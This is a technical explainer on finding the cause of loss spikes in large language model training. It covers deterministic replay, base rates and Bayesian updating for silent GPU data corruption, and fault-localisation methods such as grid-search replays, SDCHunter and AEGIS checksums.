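Restarting with skipped data changes more than the data. The scheduler may assign different machines or give a faulty GPU a different rank and therefore different work. The machines may add up gradients in a different order, which changes the rounding. The random state may also change, unless the checkpoint stores it. A spike from a faulty chip can disappear for any of these reasons.

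The spike can also disappear by chance. Suppose a chip makes an error large enough to cause a spike on one step in 500, and engineers watch the first 50 steps after the restart. The probability of seeing no further error is 0.998⁵⁰, or about 90%, so skipping the data will usually appear to have worked even though the data didn't cause the spike.

Feeding the skipped batches in later doesn't rule out a one-off hardware error. After one, the run would train normally both without those batches and when they were fed in later, as happened with PaLM. To rule out such an error, engineers need to rerun the same steps unchanged and see the spike return.

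### Changing one thing at a time

A cleaner test is therefore to restart from the last checkpoint before the spike and repeat the same steps with the same data on the same machines, ideally with settings that make healthy machines give bitwise identical results. If the spike returns, engineers can separately vary the data, the machines and the state (the weights and the optimizer's two averages).

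| What changes | What stays the same | If the spike returns | If the spike disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| State, taken from another checkpoint | Data and machines | The data may be harmful by itself, or a machine is faulty | The data alone is not enough to cause it |
| Data, taken from elsewhere in the dataset | State and machines | The state is already unstable, or a machine is faulty | The original data contributes to the spike |
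| Machines | Data and state | The original machines are not needed to cause it | A faulty machine is likely, if the spike comes back on the original ones |

If the spike occurs on any machine, but only with both the original data and the original state, it comes from an interaction between the two, like the one Molybog and colleagues infer for PaLM. Engineers should repeat each run at least once, because an intermittent fault may not appear every time. In the runs with new machines, they should keep the number of ranks and the division of work the same, since changing those can alter the rounding.

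Keeping the data the same takes some preparation. In *OPEN-1B*, a single random seed fixes the order of all the text before the software divides it among the GPUs. Each checkpoint records how many documents the job has read from each source, the state of the random number generator, and any text left over from the last document. The job can then resume at the same place, even on a different cluster. The number of GPUs affects only which rank loads which piece of text. Piece 60, for example, goes to rank 12 in a job with 48 ranks and to rank 28 in a job with 32. An engineer can also change which rank loads a suspicious piece of text, so that it goes to a different machine, and then check the per-rank logs again.

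The test is slow for a large run. If the run saves a checkpoint every 250 steps and each step takes 28 seconds, the median in the main phase of *OPEN-1B*, it takes about an hour to reach a spike halfway between two checkpoints. Running each of the three variations twice would occupy the whole cluster for about six hours. A rollback that happens to work takes much less time, but it leaves the cause unknown.

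When a training programme runs several models on the same data, comparing their spikes can partly test whether the data is responsible. The 7B and 32B models in *K2-Horizon* trained on the same batches in the same order. The 7B model had 403 spikes on the path to its final version and needed 43 rollbacks beyond the latest checkpoint, while the 32B model had 100 spikes and needed 13. Data order can't explain that difference by itself. The models also differed in size and learning rate, so the comparison doesn't show which property mattered. Checking whether their spikes fell on the same steps would test the data more directly.

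### When the data was to blame, and when it wasn't

The clearest sign of a data problem is a loss curve that follows the layout of the data. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* describes a run in which the software sorted samples by a hash, a number computed from their tokens. Identical samples have identical hashes, so duplicates ended up together, at roughly the same position in each of the 16 files that made up a training phase. The loss dipped 16 times per phase, at regular intervals. An optimizer or a faulty chip would be very unlikely to produce that pattern. Removing the duplicates from the prepared data was difficult, so the team left them in and continued training.

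It is harder to tell whether repeated phrases cause a spike. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports that reshuffling the data could make such a spike disappear, and that the same phrases also appeared in batches without a spike. Some phrases set off a spike in a larger model but not in a smaller one trained on the same data. Strange text in the batch where a spike started is therefore weak evidence that the data caused it until engineers know how often such text appears in ordinary batches.

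The team got better evidence by comparing two runs, one of which ignored repeated phrases when computing the loss. That run had far fewer gradient spikes, though some remained, and the slow growth of the gradient norm did not change. The repeated text therefore caused many of the spikes but not the slow growth. For OLMo 2, the team removed every document in which a phrase of 1 to 13 tokens repeats 32 or more times in a row. As a second safeguard, the training software still ignored such repeats when computing the loss.

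*Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* reports loss spikes in the chemistry model MIST that the data probably didn't cause. The spikes continued after the team reshuffled the data and changed the tokenizer, the program that splits the input into tokens, and the team could not trace them to any training example. Reshuffling wouldn't rule out a bad pattern that appears throughout the dataset, since it would be present in every ordering. But the spikes stopped when the team moved the model's normalization layers and lowered Adam's β₂, which makes the model design and the optimizer the more likely causes.

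## Replaying the same steps and weighing the result

Engineers can't isolate the effect of one change in an ordinary rerun, because the order of additions varies between runs, which changes the rounding. Deterministic replay avoids this by rerunning the same steps under settings that make healthy machines give bitwise identical results. If even the last bit of a number then differs, the cause is a fault or a setting the engineers missed.

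### Why the order of addition matters

*DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how the order of operations can change an FP32 result. In FP32, (10⁸ + 10⁻⁶) − 10⁸ equals 0, whereas (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 10⁻⁶ equals 10⁻⁶. The first calculation loses the 10⁻⁶ because neighbouring FP32 values near 10⁸ are 8 apart.

The backward pass of attention involves many additions like this. Hundreds of small processors inside one GPU each compute part of the same gradient and add it to a shared total. Atomic addition, the usual instruction for this, ensures that no contribution is lost, but it doesn't fix the order in which contributions arrive. The last bits of the gradient therefore vary from run to run, and the difference grows over the following steps, so a spike may not recur even if nothing is broken.

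### What has to stay the same

A kernel is a program that performs one operation on a GPU. Kernels are one of several things that engineers have to hold fixed:

| What to fix | What happens otherwise | How to fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds and data order | The job trains on different batches or makes different random choices | Restore the random state and data position from the checkpoint |
| Kernels | A library may choose a different kernel for the same multiplication | Switch off automatic selection |
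| Order of addition inside a GPU | Partial sums arrive in a varying order | Store them separately, then add them in a fixed order |
| Communication between GPUs | A failed network card can make the library combine gradients in a different order | Lock the algorithm and the number of channels |
| Parallel layout | Splitting a matrix over 4 GPUs instead of 8 groups the partial sums differently | Keep the same split |
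| Software versions and GPU model | A new release or chip may use different kernels | Keep both the same |

Training still involves random choices under these settings, but a replay repeats them. Zheng and colleagues keep the settings on throughout production training at ByteDance. If engineers switched them on only for the replay, the replay would use different kernels and add numbers in a different order from the run that spiked.

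Some operations need new code to be deterministic. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which describes a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, lists three sources of nondeterminism in the backward pass. The first was atomic addition in attention. Each processor now has its own buffer, and the software adds the buffers in a fixed order. The second was the mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks. Several GPUs wrote results into the same buffer, at positions that depended on which GPU's data arrived first, so the software now computes the positions beforehand. The third was a small matrix multiplication that the GPU splits into partial sums.

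Engineers should test whether reruns match, because turning on a deterministic mode may not be enough. In *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026), reruns of a language model on one type of Nvidia chip matched bit for bit at only 30% of positions. Switching on the deterministic mode of PyTorch, the most common training library, didn't help. The cause was a single attention routine in another library, and without it the reruns matched at every position, even on different machines. PyTorch's guarantee also holds only when the release and platform stay the same, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026).

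The simplest test is to run the same steps twice on machines that engineers believe are healthy. ByteDance's engineers run a version of this test during planned restarts. When they install new code, they sometimes go back several steps and check that the new loss curve matches the old one bit for bit (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*).

Replay also assumes that two healthy chips of the same model produce the same results. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) supports this for inference, though not for training. Outputs were bitwise identical across machines when the GPU model, software, kernels and tensor-parallel split were held fixed, so small manufacturing differences between healthy chips did not affect the outputs.

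### What determinism costs

Zheng and colleagues found that step time changed by less than 0.01%, while debugging time fell to 30% of its former level. They attribute the faster debugging to replaying a few steps to distinguish data, model, software and hardware problems.

Qiang and colleagues report a much larger slowdown from determinism. They found that the deterministic mode of FlashAttention-3 can reduce the throughput of the backward pass by up to 37.9%. The same work then takes 1/(1 − 0.379), or 1.61, times as long. If that pass normally takes a tenth of a training step, the whole step becomes about 6% longer. The slowdown comes from processors waiting for their turn to add, and a better schedule made the deterministic version up to 1.28 times faster. Making most other operations deterministic slows large training runs only a little.

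The overhead of determinism therefore depends largely on whether a team can write its own kernels. DeepSeek wrote its own and describes the overhead as minimal. A library's standard deterministic mode may use several percent of a team's computing budget for the whole run, which is hard to justify if the team sees one unexplained spike a year.

### Comparing runs of different sizes

Comparing a replay with a run on a different network or number of GPUs can hide a fault. Zheng and colleagues ran one training configuration on five network layouts without locking the communication, and within 100 steps the losses differed by several thousandths. In another test, they trained on 64 healthy GPUs, on 64 GPUs with a fault, and on 128 healthy GPUs. Changing the number of GPUs affected the loss more than the fault did.

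This is a practical problem because few organisations can spare a second full-size cluster for a replay. A smaller replay is still useful if engineers compare two copies of it with each other, as Ma and colleagues did with pairs of machines, rather than with the original loss curve. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) presents kernels that give identical results however many GPUs share a matrix, and these may also loosen the restriction.

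### Ten restarts from one checkpoint

Zheng and colleagues describe a production job at ByteDance that engineers ran ten times from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. The loss spiked sharply in run 1 and similarly in run 2. Runs 3 and 4 had no spikes, which made the engineers suspect the hardware. In runs 5, 6, 8 and 9, the loss spiked at completely different steps than in runs 1 and 2. The engineers stopped training, took the suspect machines offline and confirmed that a GPU was defective. Without the fault, the loss from that checkpoint stayed in its normal range.

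The spikes occurred at different steps, which was good evidence against bad data or a repeatable bug, since either would tend to cause a spike at the same step. It wasn't conclusive, because an unstable optimizer can also cause spikes at different steps if rounding varies between runs. The engineers established the cause by testing the machines. They would probably have blamed the software if they had stopped after run 2, having seen two similar spikes in two attempts, and might have concluded that the problem was gone if they had started with runs 3 and 4.

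In *K2-Horizon*, by contrast, five of the six restarts that reached step 199,538 spiked within a window of five steps. If random errors caused these spikes, with the same chance at every step, that chance would have to be about 30% per step to make five of six runs spike within the window. A run would then have only about one chance in a million of getting through the 38 steps between the checkpoint and the window without a spike, yet six runs did.

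That rules out errors at random steps, but not every hardware fault. One of the GPUs that Zheng and colleagues tested gave wrong results only when its inputs fell within certain ranges, so such a GPU could fail at the same step each time. In *K2-Horizon*, however, the spike did not return after the rollback to step 196,000, even in four later restarts from step 199,500, so the state of the model is the more likely explanation.

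### What each outcome excludes

The table applies to replays that engineers have already tested for determinism. They also need values from the original run, such as the loss and gradient norm, recorded at full precision, because a plotted curve can't show a difference in the last bit.

| Outcome | What it excludes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The spike returns with identical numbers on the same machines | A one-off hardware error after the checkpoint | Data, optimizer, a repeatable bug, a chip that repeats its error, or a damaged checkpoint |
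| The spike returns with identical numbers on other machines | A faulty chip acting after the checkpoint | Data, optimizer, a repeatable bug, or a damaged checkpoint |
| The spike disappears and the numbers differ from the original | Data, optimizer or a repeatable bug acting alone | An intermittent chip fault or a bug that depends on timing |
| Spikes occur at different steps in different replays | Data, optimizer or a repeatable bug acting alone | An intermittent chip fault or a bug that depends on timing, and it is still active |
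| The spike returns but the numbers differ | None of the four causes | Any of them, since the error that changed the numbers may not have caused the spike |
| Two replays on healthy machines differ | None of the four causes | Any of them, until the engineers fix the determinism |

"Acting alone" allows for a small hardware error that sets off a spike in a run already close to instability.

When rounding differs between runs, a job sometimes gets past a spike by luck on the third or fourth restart. If training is deterministic and the machines are healthy, every restart from the same checkpoint will repeat the spike exactly, so one failed restart is enough reason to change something.

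### When the replay misleads

A checkpoint may already contain damage from a hardware fault. When Zheng and colleagues injected faults into training, an alarm based on the loss sometimes never came, and when it did, it came an average of 127 steps after the error. With a checkpoint every 250 steps, an error 127 steps before the alarm has about an even chance of having happened before the latest checkpoint. Replaying from that checkpoint then repeats the spike on any machine, which looks like bad data or an unstable optimizer.

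Engineers can check a checkpoint for errors by replaying training from an older checkpoint up to the step where the job saved the newer one. The replayed weights should match the saved weights bit for bit. If they don't, and the replay ran on healthy machines, the newer checkpoint contains an error.

A software bug can also disappear on replay. In a race, the result depends on which of two operations finishes first, and a slight change in timing can hide the bug for hundreds of runs. Software memory errors can also look like hardware faults. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system that checks for silent data corruption during training at ByteDance. It once raised an alarm when the training software read invalid input and a kernel wrote outside its own memory. Two computations that should have matched gave different results, although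 the chip was working correctly.

The opposite mistake is to rule out a hardware fault because the spike came back on replay. Zheng and colleagues replayed the work that had exposed each defective GPU and found that the result was wrong in anywhere from 0.000001% to 100% of replays, depending on the GPU. If a GPU is wrong in every replay, engineers may blame the data unless they also replay the steps on other machines.

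Even a single chip can give different results when it repeats the same computation. Lei and colleagues trained a small model 50 times under identical settings on one faulty GPU, and the loss diverged from normal in only one run. They traced the fault to matrix multiplication and repeated that operation 920,000 times. Where the correct answer was −8.58 × 10²⁰, the chip sometimes returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity.

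Rebooting a machine or adding logging can also hide a hardware fault. One GPU with a memory fault passed every offline test right after a reboot, but the same fault reappeared a month later. When Zheng and colleagues added heavy logging on two defective GPUs, the GPUs' error rates fell, and NaN values appeared that the original run hadn't produced.

### How often hardware is to blame

To interpret a replay, engineers also need to know how common hardware faults are compared with other causes of spikes. The best published count comes from Lei and colleagues. Over 35 million GPU-hours, AEGIS found 18 incidents of silent data corruption on 13 faulty GPUs, and only 3 of the incidents caused a visible failure, such as an unexpected NaN. That is one visible failure per 11.7 million GPU-hours. A job with 10,000 GPUs would see one every

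$$\frac{35{,}000{,}000}{3 \times 10{,}000 \times 24} \approx 49 \text{ days.}$$

Three events are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If visible failures occur independently, the 95% confidence interval runs from one every 17 days to one every 236 days. A new cluster would probably do worse, because these GPUs had passed strict tests before they joined the cluster, and incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the period to 5 in the second as engineers removed bad GPUs.

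Figures from Meta suggest a higher rate. According to Wan and colleagues, Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs for 54 days. Zheng and colleagues cite a hardware failure every 2.78 hours in Meta's training, with 1.4% of failures due to silent corruption on GPUs. Over 54 days, that makes about 466 failures, of which 6 or 7 were silent corruption. At the same rate, 10,000 GPUs would have one silent corruption failure about every two weeks. That is more frequent than the visible failures at ByteDance but less frequent than all the incidents AEGIS found, which would come every eight days.

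Zheng and colleagues note that Google has seen silent corruption every one to two weeks in its TPU clusters. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a training run in which the software immediately replayed any step with suspicious measurements. It replayed about 0.25% of steps. Hardware corruption accounted for 6% of those, or roughly one in 6,700 of all steps, and the rest had some other explanation.

Most silent corruption has no visible effect, so finding a faulty chip after a spike doesn't prove that the chip caused it. At ByteDance's rate, a job with 10,000 GPUs would have about six incidents in 49 days, and five of them would have no effect that an engineer would notice. An engineer could easily find one of those five while searching for the cause of an unrelated spike.

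### From a base rate to a prior

The probability that hardware caused a particular spike also depends on how many spikes have other causes. Suppose that in the 49 days in which hardware causes one spike, the optimizer causes 20, about the total that Sakip and colleagues report for PaLM. The prior probability that hardware caused any given spike is then 1/21, or about 5%. If the optimizer causes only one spike in that period, the prior probability is 1/2.

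| Optimizer spikes in 49 days | Prior probability of hardware |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 20 | 5% |
| 35 | 3% |

The more stable the training recipe, the more an engineer should suspect hardware when the loss spikes. Stability varies widely, even within one model family. In *K2-Horizon*, the 375B model needed 13.8 rollbacks per 100,000 steps in its first phase, while four of the smaller models needed at most 1.2. Stability also varies within a run. After pre-training, the 375B model had four more stages, mostly at a lower learning rate, and the last had no spikes in 6,000 steps. A spike there would justify a hardware check much sooner than one in the first phase.

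The 5% is rough, since the range for ByteDance's failure rate alone would allow anything from 1% to 13%. The 6% from Gemini 2.5 is reassuringly close, but it is based on suspicious steps instead of loss spikes, and one faulty TPU may account for several of those steps.

The starting estimate for the probability of a hardware fault also depends on the symptom. In one month of ByteDance's jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs, Wan and colleagues traced three of four NaN incidents to infrastructure, which includes hardware and the software underneath the training code, and one to the engineers' own code. Four cases are too few for a reliable rate, but the estimate after a NaN should probably be well above 5%.

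### Updating after a replay

Suppose that the spike disappears when the engineers replay the same steps. Bayes' rule gives the new odds of a hardware fault:

$$\frac{P(\text{hardware} \mid \text{gone})}{P(\text{other} \mid \text{gone})} = \frac{P(\text{hardware})}{P(\text{other})} \times \frac{P(\text{gone} \mid \text{hardware})}{P(\text{gone} \mid \text{other})}$$

The likelihoods here are illustrative, because nobody has published measured ones. Say that a spike from a faulty chip disappears on replay 90% of the time, since most faults are intermittent. Without determinism, a spike with another cause may also disappear because the rounding has changed, say 50% of the time. Prior odds of 1 to 20 then become

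$$\frac{1}{20} \times \frac{0.9}{0.5} = 0.09,$$

which is a probability of about 8%. The replay has barely changed the picture.

With determinism, data and optimizer spikes should return exactly. Allow 2% for races and settings that the engineers missed. The odds become

$$\frac{1}{20} \times \frac{0.9}{0.02} = 2.25,$$

or a probability of 69%. The same observation now makes hardware the leading suspect.

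| Kind of replay in which the spike disappeared | Prior of 5% | Prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8% | 64% |
| Deterministic | 69% | 98% |

The result depends heavily on the 2%. If races and missed settings make 10% of the other spikes disappear, the 69% falls to 31%. This is a good reason to test determinism at every planned restart, when the stakes are low, rather than waiting for a spike.

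If the spike returns in a deterministic replay, the odds of a hardware fault fall to 1/20 × 0.1/0.98, a probability of about 0.5%. That figure applies only if the checkpoint was sound.

### How little a clean replay proves

Engineers may then replay the same work again and again to catch the chip making an error. If a fault recurs in 1% of replays, the probability that it stays hidden through 100 of them is

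$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

Replays can show that a machine is faulty, but they can't rule a fault out. If a hardware fault recurs in 1% of replays, an engineer who was 69% sure of it should still be 45% sure after 100 clean replays. It takes about 300 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing such a fault at least once. That number rises to about 3,000 for a fault that recurs in 0.1% of replays, and to about 300 million for the rarest fault that Zheng and colleagues measured.

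### When to stop testing and swap machines

Zheng and colleagues estimated how much computation a faulty GPU wastes, as a share of a full training run. They counted the training that engineers have to repeat separately from the search for the fault. The fault rate here is how often the fault visibly changes the loss curve.

| Fault rate | Steps until it appears | Damaged checkpoints | Repeated training | Debugging |
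|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | about 1 | at most 1 | 0.011% | 0.029% |
| 10% | about 10 | at most 1 | 0.020% | 0.29% |
| 1% | about 100 | about 1 | 0.110% | 2.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 1 or more | 1.51% | 29% |
| 0.01% | about 10,000 | 10 or more | 1.51% | 290% |

The computation needed for debugging, as a fraction of training computation, is 0.029% divided by the fault rate. At the lowest rate, finding one bad GPU by replay alone would take almost three times as much computation as training the model. Zheng and colleagues say that their debugging actually took much more computation than these estimates.

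At a fault rate of 100%, one attempt is enough to find the fault, so one attempt takes roughly 0.029% of the run, or about 23 minutes of the whole cluster's time over 54 days. Swapping machines often takes less time. Wan and colleagues put a restart with new machines at more than 10 minutes for a job with 10,000 GPUs, and 10 minutes is 0.013% of 54 days. *Leto* (2026) reports that two newer, faster recovery systems start the replacement and load the checkpoint in 35 to 59 seconds, though the job must still repeat any lost steps.

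If engineers have a suspect group of machines and healthy spares ready, they should therefore swap them before running another replay on the full cluster. They can then test the removed machines for as long as they need while training continues. ByteDance does this, and will remove a whole group of machines to get rid of one bad one. Wan and colleagues mention a case in which finding the faulty machines took more than 8 hours of stress testing. Pausing the whole job for 8 hours would take up 0.6% of a 54-day run.

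Without spares, the job must continue on fewer GPUs. Suppose the suspect group has 128 of the 10,000 GPUs and half of the run remains. Removing the group reduces computing power by 1.28% for half the run, or 0.64% of the total, and the restart uses another 0.013%. Together, that equals about 22 replays, or a little over 8 hours.

The engineers don't know the fault rate, so they can't calculate whether 22 replays will be enough. A sensible rule is to stop testing once the replays have cost as much as removing the group would. If the fault appears sooner, testing has cost less than removal would have. If it doesn't, they remove the group and have spent about twice the cost of immediate removal, which is the worst case under this rule. In 22 replays, a fault that recurs in 10% of replays has a 90% chance of appearing, but one that recurs in 1% has only a 20% chance.

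Whichever way they remove the machines, they have to restart from an undamaged checkpoint, which may be several back if the fault is rare.

The rule assumes that the engineers suspect a particular group of machines. If all 10,000 GPUs are equally suspect, the engineers can't swap them all, because, as Wan and colleagues point out, no cluster of that size has enough spare machines.

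## Finding the faulty device

When every GPU in a cluster is equally suspect, engineers have to narrow the search before they can replace any hardware. Many defective GPUs pass the chip vendor's diagnostic program, so running it on every machine and removing the ones that fail can miss the faulty device.

### Why a defective chip passes its tests

*Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports that far more defective chips pass manufacturers' tests than the industry aims for. In Google's data centres, about 5,000 chips per million turn out to be defective, at least ten times the usual target, and about 1,000 per million cause silent data corruption. At that rate, about ten GPUs in a cluster of 10,000 would silently corrupt data over the cluster's lifetime. The problem affects every type of chip that Google uses. Meta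 also had to deal with silent corruption when it began training on AMD's GPUs, according to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026).

Manufacturers rarely test a chip for more than several minutes, which is too short to expose many of these faults. Google added checks to thousands of training jobs on accelerators it knew were defective. The median rate was 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checked computation, or one every 45 days. If errors came at random, an eight-hour test would catch a chip with that rate less than 1% of the time. Vendors found nothing wrong with 36% of the suspect chips that Google returned for analysis, though some of those may have been healthy.

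A test also has to run the computation that the faulty device gets wrong. Of the 23 defective GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied, 13 had disrupted training jobs and 10 had failed offline tests built from real training work. The first wrong result came from plain matrix multiplication on only 4 of the 23, a mixture-of-experts routine on another 4, flash attention on 3, and six other kernels on the remaining 12. Common stress tests repeat large matrix multiplications, so they may never run the kernel that fails.

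Whether a stress test finds a faulty GPU also depends on the number format. All four GPUs that failed in matrix multiplication gave correct results in BF16 and FP16, so a stress test in BF16 alone would have missed all four. One failed only in FP32 and one only in the 64-bit format FP64. The other two failed in both, and also in 8-bit integers and the reduced-precision format TF32. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the FP32 and FP64 circuits fail more often because they are larger.

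Some faults depend on the input values. In tests on three defective GPUs, two got FP32 multiplication wrong across the whole input range, while the third failed only in certain bands, with errors smaller than 0.001.

Testing every chip on arrival would have missed most of the faults that Zheng and colleagues tracked. Only a quarter appeared before deployment, another quarter within two months, 10% within six months, and 40% after about a year. Once a GPU began to make errors, they usually became more frequent. The team blames wear, since the vendor's analysis suggests that heavy use gradually changes the circuits' electrical resistance.

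Mitra and colleagues instead blame manufacturing defects, because the chips fail long before the end of their expected life. Some of these defects cause errors only after a period of use. Both explanations may apply to the same chips, if a weak spot from the factory wears out first. In either case, a GPU that passed every test last year could still cause a spike today.

Hardware monitoring did not help diagnose the 23 GPUs. Memory uses an error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the hardware can detect and repair flipped ones, but the number of ECC errors was unrelated to the corruption. Temperature limits, clock speed and status registers also looked the same on defective and healthy GPUs.

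### How much vendor diagnostics catch

Estimates of the share of faulty machines that vendor diagnostics catch differ widely, even within ByteDance. Wan and colleagues estimate that Nvidia's extended diagnostics catch 70%. Zheng and colleagues measured 30% for hardware tools, and Lei and colleagues found that thorough vendor tests caught only 2 of 8 machines.

The last result is unlikely to be due to chance, because tests that caught 70% of faulty machines would catch two or fewer out of eight only about 1% of the time. Lei and colleagues point out that their eight machines had already passed strict stress tests before joining the cluster. Suppose a test catches 70 of 100 faulty GPUs and engineers remove them. The remaining 30 are the ones the test missed, so running it again will probably catch few of them. An engineer whose cluster has already been screened this way should therefore expect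 the tests to catch closer to 25% of faulty machines than 70%.

Kambli's *How-To Detect Silent Data Corruption in Distributed Training Jobs* similarly advises customers of the cloud provider Crusoe that a clean result from Nvidia's standard diagnostic does not rule out silent corruption.

### Searching with the training job

The alternative is to use the training job itself as the test. Kambli recommends swapping one machine at a time to see which one makes the results diverge, then training a small model two or three times on the suspect alone. In the guide's example, a job on 23 machines goes wrong whenever one of them is included. This works for a fault that appears nearly every time, but three runs could easily miss a rarer one, and swapping machines one by one would take far too long on a cluster of 1,200 machines.

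ByteRobust, the system that Wan and colleagues built to manage training at ByteDance, needs only two rounds of replays. In the first round, it divides the machines into groups with consecutive numbers, and each group replays a smaller version of the job. In the second round, it regroups them so that no two machines from the same first-round group are together again. With 24 machines in groups of four, the arrangement is:

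| First round | Second-round group 0 | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | | |
| Group 1 | 6 | 7 | | | 4 | 5 |
| Group 2 | | | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Group 3 | 12 | **13** | 14 | 15 | | |
| Group 4 | 18 | 19 | | | 16 | 17 |
| Group 5 | | | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 |

If machine 13 is faulty, the group with machines 12 to 15 fails in the first round, and the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails in the second. Only machine 13 is in both. In general, with *n* groups of *m* machines, machine *x* belongs to group ⌊*x*/*m*⌋ in the first round and to group *x* mod *n* in the second. The two group numbers identify a single machine if *m* ≤ *n*.

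The search works only if the fault appears in both rounds. If it has a 50% chance of appearing in each, the search succeeds only a quarter of the time. Two faulty machines can also make the result ambiguous. If they are in different rows and columns, those rows and columns cross at four machines, two of them healthy. Wan and colleagues say that each incident typically involves only one faulty machine.

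ByteRobust runs this grid search last, after diagnostics, a plain restart and a return to older code. For NaN failures, the earlier checks include running a single training step, whose correct result is known, on each machine. Across 19 jobs with at least 9,600 GPUs each, only 1.23% of failures needed the grid search. In two production jobs, NaN failures took 71 minutes to resolve on average and two hours at most.

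### SDCHunter

ByteRobust's replay uses fewer layers than the original model, which may change the computation enough to hide a fault. Zheng and colleagues therefore designed SDCHunter to replay the full model, with the original checkpoint and data, under deterministic settings. The first phase looks for a suspect group:

1. After an alarm, the software splits the cluster into two replicas, each containing half of the data-parallel groups.
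2. It gives both replicas the same batch. With eight groups, for example, groups 0 to 3 form one replica and groups 4 to 7 the other, and groups 0 and 4 can process the same text.
3. Wherever one pipeline stage passes numbers to another, the software computes a hash of them. On healthy machines, matching groups produce identical hashes.
4. If groups 2 and 6 differ, one of them is faulty. A third copy on spare healthy machines settles which one.
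5. The software removes that group, and training resumes from the last verified checkpoint.

The place where the hashes first differ also helps locate the fault. If they match going into a pipeline stage but not coming out, the fault is probably in that stage. Later mismatches are less useful, because averaging the gradients soon spreads the error to every group in the replica. An error in a weight gradient is harder to locate because weight gradients don't cross pipeline boundaries. The error would first appear one step later, after averaging has spread it to all the groups in that replica.

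The first phase replays fewer than 100 steps, and the job can resume within an hour. In the second phase, the suspect group and a healthy one replay the step that went wrong while the main job continues without them. The software compares hashes of every intermediate result, layer by layer. The first difference identifies the kernel and GPU where the error arose, usually in less than an hour. Engineers then confirm the fault by replaying the same work on that GPU many times.

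Checking every result across the whole cluster from the start would be too slow. Hashing after each kernel added 684% to the running time, compared with 4.3% for hashing only where GPUs communicate. Detailed checks can also make errors less frequent, as heavy logging did on two of the team's GPUs. The second phase depends on detailed checks, so it could miss a fault that the first phase detected. The suspect group should therefore stay out of training even if the second phase finds nothing.

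Zheng and colleagues compared SDCHunter with other methods on real defective GPUs and on faults that they injected into training:

| Method | Real faulty GPUs caught | Injected faults caught | Average delay for injected faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring system logs | 17.5% | | |
| Standard stress test | 20% | | |
| Loss or gradient norm | 25% | 16% for loss, 17% for norm | 127 steps for loss, 109 for norm |
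| Hardware diagnostic tools | 30% | | |
| Stress test with inputs chosen to expose faults | 37.5% | | |
| Limits on the optimizer's running averages | 50% | 33% | 25 steps |
| SDCHunter | 100% | 91% | 3 steps |

The 100% is less impressive than it looks because the comparison includes only confirmed defective GPUs, and ByteDance uses SDCHunter to find and confirm them. A GPU that every method missed would not be counted. The 91% on injected faults is a fairer estimate, although those faults may be easier or harder to catch than real ones. Loss monitoring does badly on both measures and doesn't identify the faulty GPU.

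### Checking the arithmetic during training

SDCHunter starts only after an alarm, and most silent corruption never causes one. Some teams therefore check for errors throughout training.

The simplest check is to compare the weights of the data-parallel copies of the model, which should be bit-identical after every update. The AI company Poolside does this periodically by comparing hashes of the weights. Its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one faulty machine that pushed the gradient norm to about 10⁶. The same machine had caused only subtle symptoms in earlier runs because the numbers passing through those models were smaller.

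Weight hashes catch errors in work that each copy of the model repeats after the ranks average their gradients, such as the optimizer's update. If a chip makes an error before the averaging, every copy receives the same wrong average and the hashes still match.

AEGIS, the system that Lei and colleagues developed, checks the arithmetic more directly. One of its methods is a checksum for matrix multiplication. Let **1** be a column of ones, so that multiplying a matrix by it adds up each row. Then

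$$(AB)\mathbf{1} = A(B\mathbf{1}).$$

For example, take

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\qquad AB=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

The rows of *AB* add up to 41 and 93. The rows of *B* add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying *A* by the column vector (11, 15) also gives 41 and 93. If a faulty chip returned 58 instead of 50, the second row of *AB* would add up to 101 instead of 93.

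The check adds little arithmetic. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes about 2*n*³ operations, and the check adds about 4*n*², or 0.05% more when *n* = 4,096. Moving the data also takes extra time.

Rounding can hide real errors. Suppose a row of *AB* has 4,096 entries, positive and negative, with sizes between 1 and 2. Rounding to BF16 changes each entry by up to 0.004, and over the whole row these changes typically add up to about 0.14. A real error of 0.1 would be indistinguishable from rounding, and a threshold low enough to catch it would cause constant false alarms.

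A GPU's matrix units multiply BF16 numbers, add the products in FP32, and round to BF16 only at the end. AEGIS avoids most of the noise by adding up the entries for its checksum before that rounding, while they are still in FP32. In tests, injected errors had to be about 10,000 times larger for checksums taken after the rounding to detect them as reliably. Some noise remains, so AEGIS adjusts its threshold during training and treats a mismatch only as a reason to check again.

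Lei and colleagues also found an inexpensive check for attention. Let *P* be the matrix of attention weights, *dO* the gradient at attention's output and *dV* the gradient for the values. The backward pass computes *dV* = *P*ᵀ*dO*. Since every row of *P* sums to 1,

$$\mathbf{1}^{T}dV = \mathbf{1}^{T}P^{T}dO = (P\mathbf{1})^{T}dO = \mathbf{1}^{T}dO.$$

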